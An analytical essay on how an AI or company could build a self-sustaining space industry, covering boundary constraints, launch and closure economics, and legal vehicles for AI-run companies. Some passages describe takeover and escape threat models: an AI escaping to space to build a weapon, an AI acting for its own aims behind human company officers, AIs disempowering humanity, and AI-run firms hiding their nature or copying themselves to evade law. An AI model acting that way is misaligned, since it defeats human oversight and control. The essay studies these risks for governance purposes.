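# The launch phase: what an AI would need from Earth before it could use the resources of space, and whether people could govern it there

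## What is the launch phase, and why does it matter?

The launch phase is the period in which an artificial intelligence that wants to use the resources of space still depends on Earth for rockets, chips, energy and money. It is relevant to a debate about how a very capable AI, or the people who control one, could dominate the world without fighting anyone. Almost all the matter and energy in the solar system lies beyond Earth, and nobody owns it. An AI could therefore gain control of nearly all of it without harming anyone or taking anyone's property.

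Jordan Stone notes in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* (2025) that the Sun holds 99.8% of the solar system's mass. The Sun shines in all directions, so a planet of radius R at distance d receives only πR²/4πd² of its light. For Earth (6,371 km and about 150 million km), that is roughly one part in 2.2 billion. Collectors that gathered a thousandth of the Sun's light would receive about two million times as much as Earth does.

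In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how a country or company that reached the resources of space first might turn a temporary technological advantage into lasting dominance, without military action and without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which, partly through better military technology, enlarged its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful largely because of that land. Unlike the asteroids, though, much of the land Russia took was inhabited, and conquest wronged the people living there.

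### Boundary constraints

The puzzle is most acute for safety proposals that would have an AI keep out of what belongs to others. A boundary constraint is a rule that an AI must not cross the boundaries of people or groups, such as their bodies, minds, property or territory, without consent. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea of boundaries in a series of essays beginning in 2022. He uses the word to mean an approximate causal separation between regions, either in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gathers his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, and the border between a state and its neighbours or international waters.

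Critch came to the idea partly through bargaining theory. Standard models of negotiation treat the "disagreement point", which is what each side gets if the talks fail, as fixed. In practice it stays fixed only if something protects it. For example, a person can refuse a bad offer because she has a home to go back to, which the other party isn't allowed to enter or burn down. On this view, boundaries provide the protection that lets each side say no.

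He also holds that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, and a better foundation for relations between people and AI. This has a practical appeal, since an AI could, for example, leave a bacterium's membrane intact without first working out what, if anything, the bacterium wants.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes as davidad, had an engineering reason for focusing on respect for boundaries. Specifying everything that people value looks very hard, and a first generation of powerful systems may not need it. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis: there is a set of features of possible futures, each understandable to humans and scored at zero or below, such that keeping every score near zero is feasible with technology within the reach of science and makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. *Boundaries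 for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) quotes him describing the target as a chain of implications: all the principles that humanity would endorse on reflection imply some property Q, and Q implies that the AI does not kill everyone. Respect for boundaries is his leading candidate for Q. He is encouraged by the example of law, where he thinks increasingly formal bright lines around definitely bad acts have done much to reduce those acts.

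Any such rule has to take consent into account. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad gives the example of a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation even if the patient had consented. Critch's more ambitious idea of "boundary protocols" would allow for such agreements, though davidad did not see how to work out the mathematics.

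In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), davidad proposed a test for whether an action crosses a person's boundary. The test compares two causal models of the world, both of which separate the person's inside from the outside by a layer of perception and action. In the first, simplified model, influence passes between inside and outside only through that layer, which statisticians call a Markov blanket. In the second, influence can take any route. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce the boundary, because it arrives through the senses, as the first model allows, but a sound that damages the body does. Encasing a house in concrete with the owner inside probably does too, since the model represents people as able to walk out to the street.

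His answers about resources matter more for the launch phase. A commenter asked about destroying all of someone's food sources without touching the person's body. In reply, davidad said that this is "almost surely not" a violation, and that withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not one, because an omission has no counterfactual impact in his sense. He concluded that designers would have to add some constructive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. He had made a similar addition when he described a "night-watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else. Its utility function has one term for violated boundaries and another for any shortfall in "baseline access to natural resources", which would be unnecessary if the first term already covered such shortfalls.

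An asteroid is a simpler case than a food supply. It has no inhabitant and no layer of perception and action, so a machine that digs it up doesn't make a model of any person less accurate. One could extend the rule to property, as *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests, but a property line exists only where somebody owns something. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from claiming even Earth orbit through use or occupation, as The Space Review notes, and no company or person owns the asteroids either. Proposals for policing space have the same problem. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a proposal to put a surveillance AI aboard every craft that leaves the solar system, partly to enforce property rights. The AI could stop one settler from seizing another's property, but someone would first have to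 decide who owns what.

If taking one asteroid crosses no boundary, neither does taking the next, so an AI could take any number of them without breaking a rule that judges each act separately. Adding davidad's baseline would presumably forbid an AI to surround the Sun with collectors and leave Earth in the dark, since people need sunlight to grow food. But the baseline only sets what people must keep, and doesn't limit what an AI may take beyond that.

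None of this refutes the case for boundary constraints as a minimum. Their supporters grant that respect for boundaries is only part of safety, and *Safety first* (2024) defends the narrower aim of preventing actively harmful outcomes and working out the rest later. But the questions left for later may include who controls most of the solar system. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), describes a future in which AIs let humanity live very well on a small fraction of the available resources and keep almost everything else. He considers this a grave loss because having so little matter would limit what people could become and how long their civilisation could last. Others dispute that losing dominance is always a disaster. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment and questions whether preventing disempowerment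 should be the top priority.

### The argument in five steps

Boundaries do apply at one place on the way to the asteroids, and that is the starting point. The machines have to leave Earth, where nearly everything they require has an owner. The launch-phase argument builds on this fact:

1. Most of the matter and energy in the solar system lies beyond Earth, and no one owns it.
2. An AI that wants to use these resources must start from Earth, with launch, chips, energy and capital that come from there.
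3. Those inputs belong to people, or to the companies and states that people run.
4. The AI must therefore buy the inputs, earn them, receive them as gifts or seize them.
5. Human rights and human control therefore apply to the AI's expansion in this period first, before it reaches anything unowned.

No single work makes the whole argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest. They describe dominance through offworld resources, and add that if international law clearly prohibited an exclusive grab, other countries would be more likely to intervene "while they were still able to". Stone contributes the idea that a modest investment from Earth could start a self-feeding industry in space. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use law and game theory to examine whether an AI would trade or fight. They argue that today's law would probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side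 does best by disempowering or destroying the other even though the conflict badly harms both. They also argue that granting AIs certain rights could reduce the danger. The moral side of the argument draws on the work on boundaries and on philosophical theories of how anyone comes to own what was unowned.

The premises are of different kinds, so different things could overturn them. The location of matter and energy is a question of physics. So is the need to start from Earth, which depends on what machines can make for themselves out of local material. Governments could change the facts about ownership, which are that nobody owns the asteroids and somebody owns the rockets and chip factories. Step 4 is partly a matter of logic, since it lists the ways to get something that belongs to someone else. Which of those ways an AI would choose is a strategic question that depends on how strong it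 is and what it could gain by continuing to deal with people.

Step 5 contains a moral claim and a strategic one. The moral claim is that the owners' rights bind the AI, so taking a launch site without consent would be wrong. The strategic claim is that the owners could in fact refuse, and that their refusal would make a difference. Either claim can hold without the other. An AI might wrong the owners by seizing the launch site and still succeed. Or a government might be able to stop a launch for which the AI had honestly paid every supplier. The government would then have the power to refuse but would still owe a justification for using it.

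### Where the launch phase ends

The launch phase is the period of years during which an industry in space would fail or stall without deliveries from Earth. It ends at the independence point, when machinery in space can maintain and enlarge itself without those supplies. Until then, a government can halt the expansion by withholding a shipment of processors, but afterwards anyone who wants to stop the industry has to interfere with it in space.

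The launch phase also matters because delay makes it more expensive for rivals to catch up. In Stone's example, a company or country spends $500 million to start a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and a competitor notices four years later. By then the swarm has grown about eighty-fold, and the competitor would have to spend about $40 billion to match it. These figures depend on his assumptions about how fast collectors can build more collectors.

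An AI could become independent of Earth without gaining power over it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A small colony of machines on an asteroid might need nothing more from Earth and still be an easy target for any state with missiles that could reach it. People could no longer control the colony by withholding supplies, but they could still use force against it. An AI might also gain a decisive strategic advantage on Earth before it went to space. It would still need rockets, but nobody could refuse to provide them, so its launch phase would be only an engineering problem.

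Stone describes the long-term future as a contest in three stages, first for Earth, then for the Sun's energy, and then for the galaxy. He roughly guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing. The launch phase falls between the first two stages, so it gives people a chance of control only if nobody has already won the contest for Earth.

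### Who might run a launch phase

The puzzle matters most when an AI acts for itself. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a hostile version, in which an AI escapes into space and gathers enough material to build a decisively large weapon, while the AIs that defend humanity stay on Earth. A peaceful AI would need the same inputs but would have to get them by agreement. It would start at a disadvantage because it is not a legal person, meaning that the law does not allow it to own property, make contracts or sue.

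A company has no such difficulty. In one of Stone's scenarios, transformative AI arrives in 2030 and speeds up robotics. One or two firms come to dominate asteroid mining under rules that let private companies sell what they extract. One of them then builds solar panels from the material it mines and uses the power to mine more. Its lead is about five years, and no rival catches up. It never needs to attack a rival, and Stone considers every step legal under current law.

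Forethought also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world without leaving Earth. If it began with $1 trillion of factories and machines, it would have to double them every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought considers this unlikely but plausible, and expects governments to have strong security reasons to step in.

A state can intervene against others and is much harder to stop than a company. It has territory, a treasury and an army, and it can license its own launches. But its citizens and firms want different things, and Forethought expects a company to find it easier to stick to a single plan. How much a state could gain in space is uncertain. A country with 60% of the world's output might secure only 60% of the new resources, unless the first to arrive can shut out the rest. But even a proportional share could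 make permanent a lead that other countries would otherwise have closed.

Who makes the decisions depends on the kind of actor. If a company's AI follows its directors' instructions, the directors decide whether to buy a rocket or steal one, and courts can hold them to account. An AI pursuing its own aims might also work through a company, with human officers who sign the contracts and apply for the licences. The two arrangements could look the same from outside, at least until the machines in space no longer needed anything that required an officer's signature.

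## What would have to be gathered on Earth first?

To start an industry in space, an AI or a company would need a seed, a rocket to deliver it, the chips and other parts the seed couldn't make, a supply of energy, and the money to pay for them. Much of this depends on the seed's design. A seed that can reproduce nearly all its own equipment needs few later deliveries, but it is likely to be heavier and harder to build.

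A seed could be a collection of equipment, like the one Barlow (2012) describes in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*. Barlow considers it misleading to picture a single machine that divides like a bacterium. Only the first robots and a "slow assembler" have to make the journey. The robots explore and gather raw material, and the assembler refines it into components for a much larger factory, which then makes more robots and assemblers.

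Someone also has to run the machines. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), astronauts operate the factory on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, while operators would probably control a factory on the Moon from computers on Earth. An AI could do this work instead. It could run a lunar factory from a data centre on Earth, because a radio signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return, but the factory would then depend on that data centre as well as on deliveries. A signal to an asteroid can take many minutes, so a seed there would have to carry enough computing power to make most decisions on site.

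### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that a self-copying industry can make for itself. The rest has to come from Earth:

imports = (1 − closure) × mass added

A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure can make 95 tonnes of a copy of itself from local material, including parts such as frames, furnaces and cables, but it can't finish the copy until the other 5 tonnes arrive from Earth. When the two factories each build a copy, they need 10 tonnes of imports, and the next round takes 20. After ten doublings, the industry weighs 102,400 tonnes and has imported 5,115 tonnes.

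Growth alone therefore doesn't make the industry less dependent on imports, since the amount it needs doubles when the industry doubles in size. Only higher closure reduces the dependence, and the last few per cent make the most difference. One tonne of imports supports 5 tonnes of growth at 80% closure, 20 tonnes at 95% and 1,000 tonnes at 99.9%.

Replacing worn-out equipment also takes imports. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, a 10,000-tonne industry with 95% closure has to import 50 tonnes a year just to stay the same size.

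Chips are likely to be the last import from Earth. Frames and mirrors are worth making in space early because they account for much of the freight and need only basic metals or glass. Chips weigh little, and making them takes extremely pure materials, precise optics and tools from many specialised suppliers. An industry in space would have to reproduce one of Earth's most complicated supply chains to save a small amount of cargo. Chips are also valuable enough to be worth shipping. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware for one gigawatt of orbital data centres would cost $25.6 billion, nearly three-quarters of the $35 billion total, if launch costs $100 per kilogram.

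Closure is measured by mass, so an industry can have a high figure and still have this kind of dependence. An industry that makes 99.9% of its mass but none of its chips can't build another working robot without a delivery. An AI might use cruder processors that are easier to make, though they would need more material and power for the same amount of computing.

It could also stockpile chips. At 99.9% closure, 1,000 tonnes of imported chips would support a million tonnes of growth, so an owner who shipped that reserve early could ignore an embargo for a long time. But chips fail, and Forethought assumes that a data centre in orbit loses about 9% of its computing power each year, based on failures in a Meta cluster on Earth. At that rate, 62% would remain after five years and half after a little more than seven, although spares in storage might last longer.

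Putting AI chips in orbit doesn't by itself end the launch phase. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, and Forethought both report that SpaceX plans a constellation of one million data-centre satellites and has applied for a US licence for it. These satellites would come entirely from Earth and could not build their own replacements, so the constellation would shrink year by year if launches stopped.

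### How heavy would the seed be?

The usual starting point is NASA's summer 1980 study of a lunar factory that could copy itself. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) reports the study's conclusion that 100 tonnes of factory hardware would have to go to the Moon. The study assumed only 80% closure, meaning that the factory could make 80% of the mass of a copy, so each new 100-tonne factory would include 20 tonnes from Earth. A factory with full closure would need more kinds of manufacturing equipment and would weigh more.

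*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2013) explores a smaller start. It models a lunar industry that develops in two-year generations towards full closure, so that only a small fraction of its final mass has to come from Earth. In one case, the industry manufactures as fast as it can and grows exponentially. In the other, it stays near 100 tonnes until full closure and only then expands, which requires fewer launches because growth before that point depends on imported parts.

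*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* estimates that 12 tonnes of equipment and parts, landed on the Moon over a few decades, would become 150 tonnes of factory hardware, about 92% of it made of lunar material.

Metzger and colleagues took the plateau near 100 tonnes as a sign that NASA had the right order of magnitude. The agreement is only modest support, since both figures come from designs on paper, not measurements of a working factory. Seeds for other purposes could be much heavier. Barlow cites about ten million tonnes for a self-copying probe to another star, including fuel for the voyage.

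More recent work by Alex Ellery, an engineer who studies self-copying machines, is more optimistic about timing. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery regards self-replication as a near-term technology and the Moon as an ideal base for manufacturing. The paper is mainly about finding traces of alien probes, but its argument depends on what a self-copying machine could make from local resources.

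AI is one of two things that have changed since the older studies. Barlow wrote in 2012 that a self-copying system would need AI far beyond anything then possible, and he expected it within a few hundred years. Ellery writes after the rapid spread of neural networks, but he doubts that language models are the right kind of AI for the job. He thinks they suit the human social world better than the physical one, because they have no direct contact with the physical world through sensors and motors. He favours systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

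The other change is the price of launch. Metzger and colleagues accepted slow growth so that they could launch less. If launch becomes cheap, an owner might prefer to land a complete 100-tonne factory at once and save many years. Cheap launch would also weaken the incentive to reach full closure, because importing the last few per cent would cost less than learning to make them. A commercial operator might therefore depend on Earth for longer than necessary, but an AI that wanted independence for its own sake would have reason to pay the extra cost.

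### Energy and computing

The seed needs power before it can make its first solar panel. Forethought calculates that arrays like those planned for SpaceX's next Starlink satellites weigh 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous power in an orbit with near-constant sunlight. One megawatt would take 17.6 tonnes, which could fit within a 100-tonne seed. Most of the Moon, by contrast, is dark for two weeks at a time. In the main asteroid belt, sunlight is about a seventh as strong as near Earth, so a megawatt would take nearly 130 tonnes of panels, more than the seed itself. Ellery suggests nuclear power as an alternative and argues that a lunar industry could build reactors like Britain's early Magnox design from local materials.

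Power also limits how fast the seed can copy itself. On Earth, electrolysis uses roughly 15 kilowatt-hours to produce a kilogram of aluminium, so 100 tonnes would take 1.5 million kilowatt-hours. That is two months of output from a one-megawatt array, not counting the energy needed to dig ore, purify silicon and shape parts. To double every month, a seed would need much more power per tonne or materials that take less energy to produce.

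The computers need power as well. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches of 150 tonnes each put about 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit, or about 41 tonnes per megawatt, including the panels and radiators. At that ratio, 100 kilowatts of computing would take up about 4 tonnes of the seed, and the computing hardware would cost roughly $2.6 million.

It's unclear whether this would be enough. Barlow expected a seed to need great skill at narrow questions, such as what an asteroid contains and whether a robot can move it, but not human-level judgment overall. An AI might need far more to live in space than to send tools there.

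### Launch

Forethought puts the present cost of reaching low Earth orbit at about $1,500 per kilogram. Its forecast depends on Starship, SpaceX's two-stage rocket, and on how many times each stage can fly. It assumes that the booster costs $60 million to build and the upper stage $30 million:

cost per kg = (booster cost ÷ its flights + upper-stage cost ÷ its flights + operating cost per flight) ÷ payload

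If each stage flies ten times, the cost is ($6 million + $3 million + $5 million) ÷ 150,000 kg, or about $93 per kilogram. Propellant and ground operations alone cost about $13 per kilogram, so that is the minimum, though it might fall to $10 if a later version carries 200 tonnes.

Launching a 100-tonne seed to low orbit costs $150 million at $1,500 per kilogram, or $10 million at $100 per kilogram. But low orbit contains no raw material. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, landing one tonne near a lunar pole means launching about four tonnes to low orbit, which raises the seed's launch cost to about $600 million or $40 million. The table applies the same correction to each of Forethought's scenarios.

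| Scenario | Flights per booster / upper stage | Cost per flight | Cost per kg to low orbit | 100 t to low orbit | 100 t to a lunar pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's typical cost | – | – | $1,500 | $150m | $600m |
| Expendable Starship | 1 / 1 | $95m | $475 | $48m | $190m |
| Booster reuse | 10 / 1 | $41m | $228 | $23m | $91m |
| Early full reuse | 10 / 10 | $14m | $93 | $9m | $37m |
| Full reuse, like SpaceX's Falcon | 25 / 25 | $7.6m | $51 | $5m | $20m |
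| Full reuse, better than Falcon | 50 / 50 | $4.8m | $32 | $3m | $13m |
| Most optimistic | 100 / 100 | $2.9m | $19 | $2m | $8m |

The cost of delivery varies more for asteroids than for the Moon. The rocket equation gives the ratio of starting mass to final mass as e^(Δv/v), where Δv is the change in speed the journey requires and v is the exhaust speed, about 3.7 km/s for methane engines such as Starship's. For a near-Earth asteroid that takes 5 km/s to reach from low orbit, the ratio is 3.9, close to the Moon's. For a journey to the main belt that takes 9 km/s, the ratio is about 11, and delivering the seed would cost about $1.7 billion at today's price or $114 million at $100 per kilogram. Real costs would be higher, because the final mass includes empty tanks and engines as well as the seed.

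All these figures are the operator's costs, and customers may pay more. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only provider of cheap heavy launch for several years, which would let it charge well above cost.

When Forethought built its model, Starship had flown 11 times and SpaceX had never caught the upper stage. The rocket has since reached orbit, first doing so on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight (CBS News, *SpaceX launches Starship on giant rocket's first flight to orbit*, 2026). On the 15th, in November, the upper stage circled Earth 14 times and returned to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico after its engines stopped too early (Greenwood, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, 2026).

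Forethought's $93 figure depends on each stage flying ten times, and SpaceX is still far from that. It has reused boosters on two flights, but Wall notes that it has yet to show a rapid reflight of either stage. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, reports that SpaceX plans to fly the next test in December with a new booster and a new upper stage, so that test would not show a reflight either. Nobody knows how many returns from orbit the heat shield can survive without expensive repairs.

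Going beyond low orbit also requires refuelling in space. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, says NASA's planned Moon landing with Starship will need an unknown number of refuelling flights in two separate orbits. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects six or eight tanker launches, while a member of NASA's safety panel has suggested as many as 22, according to Greenwood. At $14 million a flight, fuel deliveries for each landing would cost between $84 million and $308 million. A one-way cargo ship would need less fuel, since it wouldn't have to lift off again. But no mission has transferred fuel on the necessary scale, so $40 million for a seed on the Moon remains a projection.

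Even with some savings, developing a self-copying factory could easily cost more than a $600 million launch. NASA expects to spend more than $18 billion by 2030 on its lunar landers, which are a much more familiar kind of machine. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* predicts some savings because the factory doesn't have to be safe for passengers, can draw on existing industrial technology and would include many identical robots. An AI that can't legally own money would have to find a way to pay for both development and launch.

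### Growth after delivery

Once the seed is working, its mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is the starting mass and T is the doubling time. The time to reach a mass M is therefore T × log₂(M/M₀). Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use equivalent equations for energy demand and show that the time to reach a fixed limit is inversely proportional to the growth rate. The starting mass matters much less. Halving the doubling time halves the whole wait, but a seed twice as heavy saves only one doubling.

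A 100-tonne seed needs about 13 doublings to reach a million tonnes. Collectors that intercepted a thousandth of the Sun's light at Earth's distance would weigh about 3 × 10¹⁷ tonnes, if they were as light per square metre as the lightest arrays that Forethought considers. That is about a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt, but the seed would reach it in 52 doublings. The last column of the table shows how many times as much as the leader a rival starting four years late would have to invest to draw level.

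| Doubling time | To 1 million tonnes | To a thousandth of the Sun's light | Cost of starting four years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 years | 4.3 years | 280 trillion times |
| 3 months | 3.3 years | 13 years | 65,536 times |
| 7.6 months | 8.4 years | 33 years | 80 times |
| 1 year | 13 years | 52 years | 16 times |
| 2 years | 27 years | 103 years | 4 times |
| 5 years | 66 years | 258 years | 1.7 times |

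In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out a schedule for growth on this scale, in which machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The mining lasts 31 years, and 99% of the material comes out in the last four. Although each collector takes five years to build, the total mined grows a hundredfold in those four years, doubling about every seven months. This is possible because each finished collector can power the mining of material for many others. Armstrong and Sandberg left out refining and infrastructure, which would slow the process, but Jordan Stone considers their five-year construction time too long for a world with very advanced robots.

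Stone's eighty-fold figure for a rival who starts four years late implies a similar pace, with a doubling every 7.6 months. A delay of D multiplies the cost by 2^(D/T), where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of two years, the same four-year delay would only quadruple the cost.

The formula assumes that the rival's machines are no better than the leader's. Suppose the leader's industry doubles every 12 months, and a rival starts four years later with an equal seed that doubles every nine months. The rival catches up 16 years after the leader began. Each industry then weighs about 6.5 million tonnes, and most of the solar system is still untouched.

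Critics of Stone's essay also questioned whether such a gap would arise. They argued that anyone able to build a self-copying industry in space could presumably build one on Earth, so major powers would already be racing to expand and would be unlikely to let a competitor start years ahead. Stone replied that a weaker power might still overtake them by moving its effort into space sooner or by investing unusually heavily.

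All these growth times assume that the industry never runs short of imports. If rockets can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, an industry without full closure grows exponentially until it needs more than that, then adds a fixed 1,000 ÷ (1 − closure) tonnes a year. The next table follows a 100-tonne seed near a lunar pole until it reaches a million tonnes. With unlimited imports, the seed would double every year.

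| Closure | Total imports | Launch cost at $1,500/kg | Launch cost at $100/kg | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 t | $1.2 trillion | $80 billion | 205 years |
| 95% | 50,000 t | $300 billion | $20 billion | 57 years |
| 99% | 10,000 t | $60 billion | $4 billion | 19 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 t | $6 billion | $400 million | 13 years |

At low closure, faster machines hardly help. Even if the industry with 95% closure could double every month, it would still take about 50 years to reach a million tonnes, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting for parts. With full closure, monthly doubling would get it there in just over a year. Improving closure therefore shortens the wait both by removing the import limit and by letting faster machines make a difference.

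### When could the industry become independent?

The date of the independence point depends on when someone lands a suitable seed, how long the industry takes to reach full closure, and whether it can make its own chips.

The rockets may be ready first. In May 2026 Forethought estimated that Starship could reach the cost and launch rate needed for large-scale orbital computing between 2029 and 2031, if its development stayed on track. A single seed could go sooner. Landing 100 tonnes near a lunar pole means putting about 400 tonnes into low orbit, or roughly three Starship loads. A large company could afford that even at $1,500 per kilogram, but refuelling in orbit would have to work first, and someone would have to design the seed.

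Closure takes longer in the published plans. If the first equipment landed in the early 2030s and the industry then took a few decades to mature, as in the plan that turns 12 tonnes into 150, it would become independent in the 2050s or 2060s. A few decades is perhaps ten to fifteen of Metzger and colleagues' two-year generations. If advanced AI and robots could cut each generation to three months, the same sequence would take two and a half to four years. But no one has tested whether factories could improve that quickly, and some processes, such as smelting, would still be limited by the available power.

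Stone guesses that construction of a Dyson swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. A critic of his essay objected that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo.

The independence point could therefore reasonably fall anywhere from the mid-2030s, if AI greatly speeds up both the design and the growth of the seed, to the 2060s or later, if progress is closer to the older plans. Chips could delay it in either case. An industry that made everything else by 2035 would still need processors from Earth, and the effect of an embargo would depend on how many spares the industry's owner had already sent.

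## How could an AI acquire these things lawfully?

An AI that had designed a lunar factory would still need someone to sell it a rocket. Landing a 100-tonne seed near a lunar pole would cost about $600 million at today's prices, not counting development. The AI could try to earn the money by selling goods and services, working for wages or investing. But an AI isn't a legal person and can't own what it earns, so it would have to do any of these through a human or a company.

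### Agency

When a purchasing manager orders steel, the contract binds her employer and the steel mill, but not her. In law she is an agent, and her employer is the principal. Software that orders steel is not an agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, even though it seems to do the same job. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement requires both principal and agent to be persons. Software is therefore an instrument, like a telephone, and its orders count as the acts of whoever uses it.

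A case against Air Canada tested this rule. In 2022 the chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. According to *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026), the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay.

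The same principle applies to profits. Just as Air Canada is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes, it keeps the money from the tickets the chatbot sells. An AI that earned $600 million through its developer's account would have no legal claim to it, and the developer could choose not to spend it on rockets.

### Companies run by software

A company is a legal person, so an AI that controlled one could own property and make contracts through it. Bayern (2014) noted in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin already lets software do business without a bank or a human account holder. He proposed pairing such software with a limited liability company (LLC) that has no members (the legal term for an LLC's owners). Someone would found the company, sign an operating agreement that commits it to follow the software's decisions, and then resign.

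Critics replied that courts would find a way to stop this, perhaps out of fear that robots would take over the world. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers that existing statutes give software the basic capabilities of a legal person. He also thinks that removing the last human member makes little difference, because a member who has promised by contract never to change the operating agreement has no more control than an absent one. He adds that a single permissive state might be enough, because American states generally let the law of the state where a company was formed govern its internal affairs.

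In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that software could control companies and considers this very dangerous. He expects such companies to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controllers helps most. A corporate identity would also let an algorithm hide what it was while it traded and built up wealth. Hiding would be harder for a company that wanted to buy launches, because few suppliers sell them and each sale is large.

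Prison deters a human director, but ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, doubts that any penalty would deter an AI, which could also set up hundreds of companies. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two researchers.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses the economics of this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). If the law required every company to hold $100,000 against claims, an owner who ran 50 risky projects through 50 companies would set aside $5 million in total, but the victims of any one project could claim only $100,000. If a single company ran all the projects and held the same $5 million, they could claim against all of it. Pooling the risk across companies wouldn't solve this, because many of them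 may run on the same model, and one defect could make them all fail at once. The model's developer would need the strongest incentive to prevent the defect, but under current liability rules the developer pays for only a small part of the harm.

Under some proposals, humans would remain the owners. Arbel and co-authors (2026), for example, describe "A-corps", companies that humans would own and AIs would run. The company would own the computing power and other resources its AIs needed, so the AIs would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. They expect this to produce lasting organisations that respond rationally to the threat of being sued. Such a company could buy a rocket, but its human owners would own the rocket through the company.

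Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering a limited trial of a new legal entity for AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that could hold property, take on debts and go to court at the direction of an AI. It would have one member, a person or an entity, who would have to keep it adequately funded. In return, the member would not be liable for the company's debts, unless the member failed to fund it or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial would end after 30 months.

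Nay runs the company that leads the project with Delaware, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the state's Secretary of State, so neither is a neutral judge of it. They argue that without a legal home, AI-run businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of such a business from liability. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the draft in the state legislature as of 19 November 2026. She also notes that the draft would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law.

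Argentina's proposal comes closer to letting an AI keep its own money. In May 2026, the government sent Congress a bill to allow "non-human corporations", which could hold assets and sign contracts without shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

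Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argues that a defined legal category would make AI businesses easier to regulate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that it would give such companies broad access to financial, economic and political systems (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*). By August the bill was before the Senate, and the government had decided to rewrite the provisions on automated companies after weeks of objections (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026).

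### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any kind of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

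The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids state bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water or "an astronomical object", such as an asteroid. The state's definition of personhood covers the rights of both companies and individuals, so the law also stops them from giving an AI a company's legal status.

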